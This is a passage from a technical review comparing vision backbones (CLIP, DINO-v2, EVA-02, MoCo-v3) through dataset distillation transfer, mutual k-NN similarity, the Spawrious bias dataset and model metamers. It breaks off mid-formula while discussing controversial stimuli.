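Cazenavette and colleagues also ran the same transfers with trained linear probes. The table shows unnormalised test accuracy on ImageNet-1k, in per cent. The diagonal repeats each distilled set's accuracy on its own source model, and the last three rows give the reference points from real photographs.

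| Training images | On CLIP | On DINO-v2 | On EVA-02 | On MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled with CLIP | 63.0 | 56.4 | 59.7 | 39.5 |
| Distilled with DINO-v2 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 65.4 | 60.0 |
| Distilled with EVA-02 | 55.5 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 51.8 |
| Distilled with MoCo-v3 | 41.4 | 66.9 | 57.2 | 63.2 |
| Target's own centroid photographs | 53.9 | 69.5 | 58.1 | 57.4 |
| Random photographs | 31.7 | 50.3 | 37.7 | 38.8 |
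| All 1.3 million photographs | 78.7 | 83.0 | 81.7 | 76.5 |

Every target model does best with the images distilled for it, but images distilled for another model often work very well too. In five of the twelve transfers, they beat the real photographs closest to the target's own class averages. Those five include DINO-v2's images on all three other models, although the margin on CLIP is only 0.2 points. In contrast, CLIP's images reach only 39.5% on MoCo-v3, barely more than the 38.8% from random photographs, so distillation added almost nothing useful to MoCo-v3.

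Accuracy with random photographs is also a sensible baseline for transfer accuracy. A distilled image that just showed a typical goldfish would help any decent backbone recognize goldfish, as a photograph would. High accuracy on a target model is therefore weak evidence of similarity if random photographs do nearly as well. DINO-v2 reaches 56.4% with CLIP's distilled images, but it reaches 50.3% with random photographs. EVA-02 reaches 59.7% with CLIP's images and only 37.7% with random photographs, which is stronger evidence that it is similar to CLIP.

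The correlation also holds for the trained linear probe. If we divide each probe accuracy by the target's accuracy with all 1.3 million photographs, r over the twelve transfers is again 0.83. The correlation therefore doesn't depend on measuring both similarity and accuracy by which embeddings are closest, as mutual k-NN and the nearest-neighbour classifier do.

With this normalisation, however, transfer ranks the target models in the same order as mutual k-NN in three of the four rows, down from all four, because EVA-02's images now do better on CLIP than on MoCo-v3. The rankings of the source models still agree in two of the four columns, but not the same two. On CLIP, EVA-02's images now do better than DINO-v2's, as mutual k-NN would predict. On EVA-02, CLIP's images now do better than MoCo-v3's, contrary to mutual k-NN.

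The table below compares several measures of transfer, all calculated from the published figures. The ImageNet-100 row uses the same mutual k-NN scores as the others, which is a slight mismatch if those scores come from images of other classes.

| Measure of transfer | r, twelve transfers | r, six averages | Largest gap between directions, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, nearest neighbour, as published | 0.83 | 0.86 | 10.6 |
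| ImageNet-1k, linear probe, divided by full-data accuracy | 0.83 | 0.84 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet-1k, linear probe, divided by accuracy with the target's own distilled images | 0.76 | 0.79 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet-100, linear probe, divided by full-data accuracy | 0.74 | 0.80 | 11.7 |

The correlation is positive and fairly high in every row. But these are four views of the same four models, not four independent confirmations.

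### Why transfer has a direction

Mutual k-NN, like any symmetric score, cannot predict how transfer between two models differs by direction, because it gives the same value in either order. Images distilled using DINO-v2 reach 95.5 on EVA-02, while those distilled using EVA-02 reach only 86.1 on DINO-v2. In the nearest-neighbour results, the two directions differ by between 4.3 and 10.6 points for every pair.

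Two models might differ in this way because one relies on a wider range of features than the other. For example, model A might recognise cats by either their faces or their fur, and model B only by their faces. Images distilled for B would show cat faces, which A also recognises, but images distilled for A might consist largely of fur, which B can't use. Transfer would then be good from B to A and bad from A to B. This difference would show which model relies on the wider range of features, which a similarity score that is the same in both directions can't do.

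The published differences may come from the normalisation. Each accuracy is expressed relative to a reference for the target model, and that reference differs between the two directions. The reference is more likely to be the target's nearest-neighbour accuracy with its own distilled images than its full-data probe accuracy. EVA-02's probe reaches 81.7% with all the photographs, so a normalised accuracy of 95.5% would mean a raw accuracy of 78%. An untrained nearest-neighbour classifier using DINO-v2's distilled images would then have beaten a trained probe using EVA-02's own distilled images, which gets 70.3%.

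The choice of baseline greatly affects whether transfer between two models seems symmetric. With trained probes on ImageNet-1k, CLIP reaches 68.7% of its full-data accuracy using DINO-v2's distilled images, and DINO-v2 reaches nearly the same share, 68.0%, using CLIP's. If we instead divide by each target model's accuracy with its own distilled images, the figures become 85.9% and 75.2%, and the direction seems important. The transfer itself is the same, but DINO-v2 does very well with its own images, so other models' images are compared against a higher baseline.

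Some of the asymmetry is probably real. On ImageNet-100, with trained probes, EVA-02 reaches 87.5% of its full-data accuracy using MoCo-v3's images, while MoCo-v3 reaches only 75.7% using EVA-02's. On ImageNet-1k, the gap is in the same direction but only 2.3 points. It isn't clear why having ten times as many classes would shrink the gap so much, though the ImageNet-1k run also used fewer augmented copies of each image. It is hard to know how much of any single gap is due to the models until someone repeats the distillation with different random seeds.

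The reference accuracy also affects the comparison along the rows, because each row contains three targets and so three references. The perfect agreement along the rows therefore depends on an unspecified choice. The weaker agreement down the columns does not, because all three results in a column share one reference, which can't change their order.

### Is DINO-v2 similar to the others, or just better?

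DINO-v2 has the highest full-data accuracy of the four backbones, and its distilled images also transfer best. In the nearest-neighbour results, the average accuracy on the other three models is 88.1 for DINO-v2's images, 74.1 for EVA-02's, 73.8 for MoCo-v3's and 62.8 for CLIP's. Cazenavette and colleagues suggest that a model's quality affects how well its images generalise.

The correlation is hard to interpret because a backbone's quality could raise both measures. A good backbone might yield clear images that any other backbone can use. It might also have high mutual k-NN scores, since Huh and colleagues hold that capable models are more alike. Transfer and mutual k-NN would then be correlated even if the similarity of two models had no effect on transfer between them.

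Similarity alone doesn't explain how well a model's distilled images transfer to other models. EVA-02's mutual k-NN scores with the other three models average 0.32, slightly above DINO-v2's 0.30, but its images do 14 points worse. Model quality, at least as measured by full-data accuracy, isn't a full explanation either. MoCo-v3 has the lowest full-data accuracy of the four models, but its images transfer about as well as EVA-02's and much better than CLIP's.

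Transfer may depend more on how well each distillation run succeeded than on the quality of the backbone. Ranking the distilled sets by accuracy on their own source models gives the same order as ranking them by transfer. However, MoCo-v3 and CLIP are almost tied on their own images, and four models are too few to confirm this.

Comparing EVA-02 and MoCo-v3 as targets gives the best evidence that transfer depends on the particular pair of models. They reach 95.5 and 91.7 with DINO-v2's images, but 72.3 and 46.6 with CLIP's. CLIP's quality can't explain the larger gap, because both targets received the same images. A likely reason is that EVA-02 learned to predict the features of a CLIP-style model, while MoCo-v3 had no such connection. The gap with DINO-v2's images may be small partly because both results are near 100, but that alone can hardly explain why one gap is 4 points and the other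 26.

Mutual k-NN shows this contrast much less clearly. EVA-02's score is 0.08 higher than MoCo-v3's whether the comparison model is CLIP or DINO-v2. Transfer therefore seems to depend on something specific to CLIP and EVA-02 that mutual k-NN largely fails to capture. If this holds for more models, the disagreements between the two measures would be at least as interesting as their correlation.

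### What the paper doesn't report

Cazenavette and colleagues don't state the reference accuracy, the value of k, or which images they used to compute mutual k-NN and how many. They say only that they used the measure that Huh and colleagues introduced. They report the normalised accuracies and mutual k-NN scores without error bars. They link to their code, which may specify these settings.

The missing settings affect how to read scores such as 0.39. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), which re-examines the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis on much larger collections, notes that mutual k-NN approaches 1 as k approaches the number of images. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that scores between vision and language models fall sharply on larger collections if k stays fixed, but remain stable if k grows in proportion. A score of 0.39 could therefore mean close agreement on a large collection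 or much looser agreement on a small one. Comparing it with the 0.16 that Huh and colleagues found between image and language models would also be a mistake.

A change that affected all six scores equally would not change the correlation. But a different k could also change which models look closest, because a small k compares only near-duplicates and a large k takes in broader categories. The choice of images could have the same effect. Bangachev and colleagues point out that a representation depends on both the trained model and the data it processes, so the models alone are unlikely to explain how similar two representations are. The correlation would be more impressive if the mutual k-NN scores came from a collection other than ImageNet, since the similarity would then have carried over from one kind of picture to another, whereas with ImageNet photographs both measures would concern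 the same classes.

Mutual k-NN is otherwise a reasonable measure, as Gröger and colleagues found that agreement on neighbours survives correction for chance. The more serious limitation is that the correlation comes from only four backbones and one distillation method. Adding backbones would take substantial resources but be straightforward. Researchers can also check whether the same pairs of models transfer well when the images come from another distillation method, such as Statistical Flow Matching from Xia and colleagues or CLP-DD, which *Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models* (2026) introduced.

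## Does transfer between models depend on the models or on the distillation method?

If the correlation between transfer and mutual k-NN reflects the models and not just Linear Gradient Matching (LGM), other distillation methods should produce a similar pattern. Three later papers distilled ImageNet-100 with the same four backbones and published full tables of cross-model accuracy. Xia and colleagues used Statistical Flow Matching (SFM), *Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models* used CLP-DD, and Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used an image generator in *Self-Supervised Representation-Guided Generative Dataset Distillation*. The method strongly affects how well the images transfer, but it has much less effect on which pairs of models transfer best, at least when it optimises the images directly.

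### What the images encode

Xia and colleagues noticed that the probability errors in LGM's gradient, which scale each image's embedding, hardly depend on the random probe W if its weights are small. All scores are then close to 0, and softmax gives each of the C classes a probability near 1/C. The error is about 1/C − 1 for the correct class and 1/C for every other class. If every class has the same number of images in the batch, row c of the gradient becomes

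∂ℓ/∂W_c ≈ (C − 1)/C² · (m_rest − m_c),

where m_c is the mean embedding of class c and m_rest is the mean embedding of all the other images. Xia and colleagues call this difference a "flow".

In the earlier example, with one real cat at (2, 1) and one real lorry at (1, 4), the formula gives a cat row of ¼ × (−1, 3), or (−0.25, 0.75). The actual gradient was (−0.16, 1.20), which points only 11 degrees away.

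The difference m_rest − m_c is proportional to the overall mean minus m_c. LGM therefore optimizes the distilled images so that their embeddings are arranged around their common centre in the same pattern as the real class means. Shifting all the embeddings by the same amount, or scaling them all by the same factor, doesn't change the loss. The pixels of a distilled set roughly encode where the source model puts each class mean. The set should transfer well if the target model also places the images in the pattern of its own class means. How photographs are arranged within a class has almost no effect on transfer, although it can affect mutual k-NN.

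The approximation requires probabilities near 1/C, so it depends on how LGM draws W. Xia and colleagues derive the variance of each probability as (exp(σ²) − 1)/C², where σ is the standard deviation of the weights times the length of the embedding. They take that length to be around 1 because the backbones end with layer normalisation. But the basic form of layer normalisation gives each entry a variance of 1, so an embedding of 768 numbers would have a length of about 28, unless the model's learned rescaling changes it. These are the consequences for the three published descriptions of W:

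| Description of W | Standard deviation of weights | Typical variation of a probability around 1/C |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | 0.01 | 28% |
| LGM appendix (PyTorch default) | 0.021 | 63% |
| LGM main text | 1 | approximation fails |

Variation of 63% is large enough to matter. To first order, it adds a term to the gradient that depends on how the embeddings spread in different directions, so LGM may match slightly more than class means alone.

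In practice, the extra term seems to matter little. Xia and colleagues ran LGM with a new random W in every iteration, with one fixed W throughout, and with the formula that leaves W out, using one augmented copy of each image. For images distilled with CLIP, average accuracy over the four backbones was 64.9%, 64.4% and 64.3%, respectively. For every source model, the three results differed by at most 0.8 points.

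### Statistical Flow Matching

If class means are what matters, there is no need to estimate them again from a small batch in every iteration. With one augmented copy, LGM uses only about one real photograph per class in each iteration, so the images have to follow a target that keeps jumping around. SFM instead computes the class means once, from all the real training images, and minimises

L_SFM = 1 − cos(F_real, F_syn),

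where F_real lists the differences m_rest − m_c for all classes in the real data, and F_syn does the same for the synthetic images. F_real stays constant throughout. The pyramid, the augmentations and the 5,000 iterations are the same as in LGM.

With one augmented copy, this change raises average accuracy from 83.5% to 87.7% on the source model and from 68.3% to 79.7% on the other three models. The 79.7% is slightly higher than the 77.8% that LGM reaches with ten copies. Some of the benefit of LGM's repeated augmentation therefore probably comes from using more real photographs, since ten copies use ten times as many. SFM needs about as much memory as LGM for the same number of copies, so its large memory savings come from working well with only one copy.

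### CLP-DD

CLP-DD doesn't match gradients or means. In each iteration, it calculates the probe that the current synthetic images would produce, then changes the images to make that probe better. Let X be the table of synthetic embeddings, with one row per image, and Y the table of their labels, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The probe W here has one column per class and minimises

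½‖XW − Y‖² + (λ/2)‖W‖².

The first term penalises wrong scores and the second penalises large weights. This is ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

W* = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y.

For ImageNet-100 with one image per class, XXᵀ is only 100 by 100, so solving for W* is fast. CLP-DD then tests W* on four real photographs per class, using the outer loss

L = −(1/M) Σ log [ exp(xᵢ·w*_yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·w*ⱼ / τ) ],

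where M is the number of real photographs, xᵢ is a photograph's embedding, yᵢ is its class and w*ⱼ is the column of W* for class j. This is ordinary cross-entropy with the scores divided by a temperature τ of 0.07, which sharpens the probabilities. Backpropagation carries the derivatives of L through the formula for W* and the frozen backbone to the pixels.

The CLP-DD paper reports 85.0% average accuracy on the source model for ImageNet-100. On ImageNet-1k, CLP-DD averages 68.2%, about the same as LGM, and with DINO-v2 it runs almost 14 times as fast. But its images transfer badly. On ImageNet-100, their average accuracy on the other three models is between 50.9% and 52.3%, depending on the source. All twelve transfers do worse than one random photograph per class. For example, DINO-v2 reaches at most 57.2% with another model's CLP-DD images, compared with 74.8% with random photographs.

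The outer loss also affects transfer much more than it affects accuracy on the source model. Replacing cross-entropy with squared error lowers the accuracy of DINO-v2's images from 89.2% to 88.3% on DINO-v2 itself, and from 50.9% to 37.5% on average across the other models. The choice of loss also changes which target seems closer to DINO-v2. DINO-v2's images do better on MoCo-v3 than on CLIP with cross-entropy (52.0% vs. 46.8%), but worse with squared error (31.3% vs. 39.6%). The order still reverses when each accuracy is divided by the target's accuracy with its own images.

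### How much LGM's safeguards contribute

LGM's measures against overfitting also affect transfer much more than source accuracy. The table combines ablations by Cazenavette and colleagues with reruns by Xia and colleagues (one copy) and Li and colleagues (three copies). All figures are average accuracies on ImageNet-100, in per cent.

| Version of LGM | On the source model | On the other three |
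|---|---|---|
| Full method, ten copies | 87.2 | 77.8 |
| Three copies | 86.2 | 75.8 |
| One copy | 83.5 | 68.3 |
| No augmentation | 68.6 | 33.3 |
| Ten copies, no colour decorrelation | 86.5 | 76.4 |
| Ten copies, no pyramid | 85.7 | 67.1 |

Removing the pyramid lowers accuracy by 1.5 points on the source model and 10.7 points on the others. Without augmentation, cross-model accuracy falls by more than half and no longer depends much on the source model, with averages for each source between 31.6% and 35.3%. Colour decorrelation makes little difference overall, but without it, images distilled using CLIP score 6 points lower on other models.

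CLP-DD crops its images and adds noise, but it appears to optimise pixels directly instead of using a pyramid, and the resulting images are highly textured. The lack of a pyramid could explain part of its poor transfer but is unlikely to explain all of it, because LGM without a pyramid still averages 67.1% on other models, though with ten augmented copies. Combining CLP-DD's loss with LGM's pyramid would separate the effect of the loss from that of the pyramid.

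These differences also make the published comparisons easy to misread. In Xia and colleagues' tables, "LGM" refers to LGM run with one augmented copy, and an asterisk marks the original results, which used several. In the CLP-DD paper, "LGM" averages 68.6% on ImageNet-100, the same as the original version without augmentation. CLP-DD's large lead is therefore over a weakened version of LGM, as the paper's label "DSA-free" indicates (DSA is the augmentation technique). In the same paper, the full LGM scores 87.0% on ImageNet-100, compared with 85.0% for CLP-DD.

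### The same pairs of models with different images

Photographs and generated images are a useful contrast because nobody optimised their pixels for a backbone. Xia and colleagues tested each model's centroid photographs on the other models. Li and colleagues' method, SRG, uses a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. SRG groups the real embeddings of each class into clusters. The early denoising steps steer each image towards a real photograph near the centre of its cluster. The later steps use the backbone's derivatives to move the image's embedding towards that centre and away from other classes.

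The methods differ in overall accuracy, so we divide each cross-model accuracy by the target model's accuracy with images distilled for it by the same method. The table shows the range of these shares over the twelve transfers on ImageNet-100 and their correlation with the mutual k-NN scores published by Cazenavette and colleagues. We calculated the shares and correlations from the published accuracies. SRG used five images per class, and the other methods used one.

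| Training images | On the source model | On the other three | Share of target's own-source accuracy | r with mutual k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid photographs | 80.6 | 78.5 | 92–102% | 0.24 |
| SRG, five per class | 89.1 | 86.9 | 96–99% | 0.05 |
| SFM, one copy | 87.7 | 79.7 | 76–97% | 0.64 |
| LGM, ten copies | 87.2 | 77.8 | 74–98% | 0.71 |
| CLP-DD | 85.0 | 51.8 | 55–65% | 0.61 |

Real photographs work almost equally well whichever model chose them. EVA-02 performs slightly better with CLIP's centroid photographs than with its own. Accuracy falls by up to a quarter when LGM's images are used on another model, and by more than a third in every case with CLP-DD's. It would therefore be meaningless to call two models "80% similar" because 80% of the accuracy transfers, without specifying the method.

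The correlation with mutual k-NN is 0.61 for CLP-DD and 0.71 for LGM, but six pairs of models are far too few to establish a difference. The similarity of the correlations is more surprising, given how different the accuracies are. The shares also agree across methods, with a correlation of 0.92 between LGM and SFM and 0.83 between LGM and CLP-DD. CLIP and MoCo-v3 are the worst pair under all three methods.

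### Real differences or strange images?

One explanation is that distilled images amplify real differences between models. A photograph contains features that every model can use, but a distilled image contains mostly the features the source model relies on. A target model that relies on different features does badly with distilled images, even though both models handle photographs well.

The agreement between LGM and CLP-DD supports this explanation. The two methods use different losses and produce very different-looking images, so they are unlikely to share accidental flaws. If we average the two directions for each pair of models, the correlation between the methods is 0.91. Without CLIP and MoCo-v3, it is still 0.76.

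Centroid photographs also show a faint version of the same pattern. The correlation between their transfer scores and mutual k-NN rises from 0.24 to 0.82 after averaging the two directions for each pair of models, which removes large differences between source and target. But the six averages range only from 96% to 99%, compared with 76% to 96% for LGM. We would expect this if distillation amplified the pattern, though the small differences among the photographs' averages could also come from the choice of a few photographs.

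The other explanation is that transfer measures how models respond to patterns that never occur in photographs. Two models might classify every real pineapple the same way, yet only one might classify a particular artificial texture as a pineapple. The best evidence for this comes from CLIP and MoCo-v3. Of the other three models, MoCo-v3 provides the centroid photographs that work best on CLIP, with 75.5% accuracy, but the LGM images that work worst, with 65.6%. In the other direction, one SRG image per class made with CLIP gives 75.1% on MoCo-v3, compared with 55.7% for LGM in Li and colleagues' rerun. They suggest that the generator's images don't overfit to the backbone because the generator has learned what objects look like.

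Small implementation details can also change the result for a single pair of models. Xia and colleagues used an early version of the LGM code that added noise with a mean of 0.5 instead of 0, which brightened the images during distillation. Correcting this raised the accuracy of EVA-02's SFM images on MoCo-v3 from 70.5% to 76.6%. It added about 1 point on CLIP and DINO-v2, and made almost no difference on EVA-02 itself. A gap of 6 points between two pairs of models may therefore be due entirely to the implementation.

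However, any good backbone can use a recognisable picture, so the nearly perfect transfer of natural-looking images doesn't show that the models are nearly identical. With five images per class and no guidance from any backbone, the diffusion model's images give 89.0% accuracy on DINO-v2. Guidance from DINO-v2 raises this to 93.2%, and guidance from the other three models raises it to between 90.6% and 91.1%. Images guided by the other models therefore reach over 97% of the accuracy of those guided by DINO-v2, but only 40% to 50% of the gain from guidance.

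Transfer probably depends partly on the models and partly on the distillation method. The ranking of the pairs is too consistent across LGM, SFM and CLP-DD to come from one method alone, so it very likely reflects the models. But it reflects both how the models organise photographs, which mutual k-NN on photographs measures, and how they respond to unusual images, which it doesn't. The choice of loss can also change a ranking, since the order of CLIP and MoCo-v3 reverses between CLP-DD's two outer losses. A ranking is therefore more reliable when several methods agree on it, though the size of the gaps is not very reliable even then.

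### Fitting a map between two embedding spaces

Distilled images also allow a more direct comparison, which Xia and colleagues introduced to improve accuracy and call classifier inheritance. Suppose DINO-v2 is the source and CLIP is the target:

1. Train a classifier f on DINO-v2's embeddings of the full real dataset.
2. Compute both models' embeddings of the distilled images.
3. Fit a linear map P that turns CLIP's embeddings into DINO-v2's, by minimising ‖φ_DINO(x) − Pφ_CLIP(x)‖² over the distilled images.
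4. For a real test photograph, compute CLIP's embedding, apply P and let f predict the class.

Step 3 uses no labels. Classifier inheritance tests whether a linear transformation, such as a rotation or an uneven stretch, can turn one model's embeddings into the other's. An ordinary transfer test trains a new probe on the target and measures only whether that probe can separate the classes.

Xia and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-100 with DINO-v2 as the source. They also tested images from MGD³, a diffusion method that uses none of the four backbones. The table gives percentage accuracy with a new probe and with the inherited classifier.

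| Images | CLIP, new → inherited | EVA-02, new → inherited | MoCo-v3, new → inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFM | 78.6 → 82.1 | 86.2 → 88.8 | 80.5 → 80.6 |
| LGM, one copy | 70.8 → 76.7 | 82.4 → 84.6 | 72.5 → 75.1 |
| MGD³ | 64.4 → 71.4 | 77.0 → 82.6 | 71.9 → 74.6 |

A map fitted to SFM's distilled images also works on real photographs. With it, DINO-v2's classifier correctly recognises 88.8% of them from EVA-02's embeddings. The map also works better than one fitted to the more natural images from MGD³. These results are evidence that distilled images reveal more than strange responses to strange patterns, because a map based only on such responses should fail on real photographs.

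Among the SFM targets, EVA-02 reaches 94% of its full-data accuracy, MoCo-v3 90% and CLIP 89%. Ranking these models by mutual k-NN with DINO-v2 gives the same order, but two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six.

The accuracies are still an indirect measure of how well the spaces match. The classifier f was trained on every labelled photograph in the dataset, so it can predict the right class despite some errors in the map. The map is also hard to determine from so little data. A map between two 768-dimensional spaces has about 590,000 weights, and ImageNet-100 provides only 100 distilled images, although random crops and noise can supply more variations. The squared error of P on real photographs not used to fit it would be a better measure of similarity, and it would require neither labels nor a classifier.

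## What can synthetic images show about two models that a similarity score cannot?

CLIP and MoCo-v3 have a mutual k-NN score of only 0.18. They evidently organise photographs differently, but the score doesn't show how. Distilled images might, because people can look at them. Cazenavette and colleagues propose that distillation makes a mismatch between two embedding spaces visible in the images it produces. Each of their four backbones produces images in its own "style", which they think may reflect whether the model concentrates on structure, texture or colour. CLIP and MoCo-v3, the least aligned pair, produce very different styles regardless of class. Cazenavette and colleagues attribute the styles to "each model's unique set of biases" on their project page, though they claim only that the images partially reveal how a model sees. They don't describe the individual styles in words or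 measure them. Their best evidence comes from a dataset with a known bias built into it.

### Dogs and their backgrounds

Spawrious contains pictures of four dog breeds. In the training set, each breed always appears in front of the same kind of background, and the test set swaps the backgrounds between breeds.

| Breed | Background in training | Background in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Forest | Mountain |
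| Corgi | Desert | Forest |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Snow |
| Labrador | Snow | Desert |

A probe can fit the training set perfectly by recognising either the dog or the scenery. Only the test set separates the two. Every test background belonged to another breed during training, so a probe that relied entirely on scenery would score 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. These are the test accuracies in per cent:

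| Training images | CLIP | DINO-v2 | EVA-02 | MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 50.4 | 78.1 | 50.1 | 35.8 |
| Distilled, one per breed | 43.1 | 80.8 | 36.5 | 32.7 |
| Centroid, one per breed | 44.8 | 80.2 | 38.1 | 30.5 |
| Random, one per breed | 46.2 | 68.1 | 33.3 | 31.8 |

With the full training set, DINO-v2 reaches 78% and MoCo-v3 only 36%, although the two models are less than 7 points apart on ImageNet-1k. (These figures are from the paper's table and figure caption. Its running text gives 81% and 37%.) The images distilled with DINO-v2 show the right breeds, somewhat abstractly, while those distilled with MoCo-v3 are almost indecipherable apart from the forests, deserts, mountains and snow. Cazenavette and colleagues conclude that MoCo-v3 focuses on the backgrounds instead of the dogs.

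The accuracies support a milder conclusion, that MoCo-v3's embeddings contain information about the breed but probably change more with the background than with the dog. The MoCo-v3 probe scores 36%, far above the 0% that the background alone would give, so it must often use the dog. Its probe also reaches 72.3% on the 120 breeds of Stanford Dogs, which shows that MoCo-v3 can tell breeds apart when the backgrounds don't interfere. A stronger effect from the background would also explain the distilled images. LGM's images roughly encode the differences between class means, and each difference here combines a breed with a background, so the distilled image will mostly show whichever has the larger effect on the embedding.

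A distilled image of a bulldog can reasonably consist largely of forest, because forests do identify bulldogs in this training set. The images add little to the diagnosis here, since Spawrious contains the misleading cue by design and anyone who sees an accuracy of 36% can guess the cause. Distilled images would be more useful for a dataset whose misleading cue was unknown.

Waterbirds, a similar dataset with only two classes (land birds and water birds), gives weaker evidence. With the full training set, DINO-v2 again does best (95.5%) and MoCo-v3 worst (74.3%). But with their own distilled images, CLIP, EVA-02 and MoCo-v3 all score between 77.8% and 78.0%. Land birds make up 77.8% of the standard test set (4,510 of 5,794 pictures), so these three probes may be labeling nearly every picture as a land bird.

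### How far to trust the pictures

The Spawrious images are suggestive, but Cazenavette and colleagues already knew the scores when they interpreted the images, and the figure caption gives readers the scores too. Someone who has just read that MoCo-v3 fails will look for missing dogs. A fairer test would be to show the images to people who don't know which backbone produced them and ask them to name the breed. It would also include CLIP and EVA-02, whose probes score about 50%, so the dogs in their images should be harder to recognise than DINO-v2's and easier than MoCo-v3's.

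The appearance of a distilled image also depends on the method. With the same backbone, LGM's images are little more than blobs of colour without augmentation, and they fill up with fine patterns without the image pyramid. *Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models* repeated the Spawrious experiment with CLP-DD and got 78.3% for DINO-v2 and 33.2% for MoCo-v3, close to LGM's results. But CLP-DD's textured ImageNet images don't resemble natural pictures, so a good score on Spawrious probably doesn't require recognisable dogs.

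LGM used the same pyramid and augmentations for all four backbones, so these can't fully explain why DINO-v2's images show dogs and MoCo-v3's don't. They could still suit one backbone better than another.

Neuroscientists have met the same problem. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that constraints which make synthetic images look natural can hide how strangely a network behaves. When they added a penalty for rough textures, people recognised more of the images made with an ordinary network, although the network hadn't changed. They always looked at examples informally before running an experiment, but could predict only the largest effects.

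### What a model can't tell apart

Cazenavette and colleagues also used DINO-v1, an earlier model trained only on ImageNet, to distil ArtBench, a collection of artworks in ten styles. They present the results as pictures, without accuracies. To check that the method hadn't copied its training data, they compared each distilled image with the nearest artwork in DINO-v1's embedding space. For Realism, Renaissance and Romanticism, the nearest artworks were black and white, while the distilled images were colourful. Cazenavette and colleagues take this as evidence that DINO-v1 generalises well beyond photographs. It might also mean that colour has little effect on DINO-v1's embeddings of these images, although the nearest artworks may not be close enough to show this.

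Feather and colleagues looked for such pairs deliberately. In the study of human vision, metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look the same, such as two mixtures of light that both appear yellow. A model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces almost the same activations in a chosen layer of a network. To make one, Feather and colleagues recorded the activations a for a photograph, started a second image from random noise, and adjusted its pixels to minimise

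‖a′ − a‖ / ‖a‖,

where a′ are the activations for the second image. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched far better than those of two random photographs, and if the network assigned it the same class as the original.

They then asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. People recognised metamers from the early layers of ten image classifiers but did little better than chance on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without labels, including MoCo-v2, the predecessor of MoCo-v3. Feather and colleagues also showed late-layer metamers from one standard network to 28 others, which generally didn't recognise them either. The metamers that other networks did recognise were largely the ones that people recognised. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores certain changes that neither people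 nor other networks ignore.

Metamers transferred better when they came from networks with adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images altered to fool it. Feather and colleagues think this training removes some of a network's peculiarities.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, turned the same idea into a score for two models. They start from a set of photographs X and use model A to make a matching set X′ that A represents in nearly the same way. Then they measure how similar the two sets are for model B:

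STIR(B | A) = average of CKA( B(X), B(X′) ).

STIR stands for "similarity through inverted representations". It uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that compares two tables of pairwise similarities. Researchers usually apply CKA to two models' embeddings of the same images, but STIR applies it to model B's embeddings of two sets of images. The score is near 1 if B ignores the same changes as model A.

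Nanda and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-18s, which are small image networks, on CIFAR-10. The two networks in each pair started from different random weights.

| Pair of networks | Ordinary CKA on photographs | STIR in the two directions |
|---|---|---|
| Both with standard training | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 |
| Both with adversarial training | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 |
| One of each | 0.536 | 0.405 and 0.509 |

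By ordinary CKA, the two standard networks are nearly identical, and slightly more alike than the two adversarially trained ones. By STIR, the adversarially trained networks are much more alike than the standard ones. The standard networks assign the same class to only 52% or 35% of the synthesised images, depending on which network was used to make them, even though both networks have the same architecture, training data and loss. This is a reason for caution about any high similarity score computed from photographs alone.

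In the mixed pair, STIR depends on the direction. Images made with the standard network score 0.405 on the adversarially trained one, and images made with the adversarially trained network score 0.509 on the standard one. No symmetric score can capture this difference, which Nanda and colleagues explain with the example of a model that produces the same output for every input. It would ignore everything that another model ignores, but the reverse wouldn't be true. *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers* (2023) uses the two directions to separate what a network forgets during further training from what it newly learns to ignore.

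As in distillation, the results depend on the search method, because each search finds only some of the images that share nearly the same embedding. When Nanda and colleagues searched for images that A can't distinguish from the originals but B represents as differently as possible, STIR fell below 0.1 for every pair, even the two adversarially trained networks. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) found the opposite effect with a gradient-free search for images that a network treats like the original but that differ from it as much as possible. For late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these images far better than they recognised ordinary metamers. A failure to recognise metamers therefore shows that two models ignore different things, but the size of the failure depends partly on the search.

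Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, made each metamer with several networks, switching to the next one every ten steps. An image that has to work for four different networks can't rely on the peculiarities of just one. This method made late-layer metamers recognisable for convolutional networks, an older design that applies small filters across the image. It didn't work for ordinary vision transformers, the type Cazenavette and colleagues used for all four of their backbones. Adversarially trained transformers produced images that looked natural but that other networks recognised poorly, so a natural-looking image won't necessarily transfer.

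Metamers are also used beyond image classifiers. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies them to networks that process graphs, and *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) applies them to models of visual encoding.

### Agreement that holds only for photographs

Two accurate classifiers agree on most test photographs because both are usually right. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) illustrates how little this agreement reveals about their methods. Suppose that owners photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with expensive cameras. One network might learn to distinguish pets from wild animals by the animal itself, and another by the type of camera used. Both would give the same answers on these photographs, but they would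 disagree about a tiger photographed with a phone.

Golan and colleagues create such cases by optimisation. Starting from noise, they change an image until model A sees, for example, a 7 and not a 3, while model B sees a 3 and not a 7. The quantity they maximise is

min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) },

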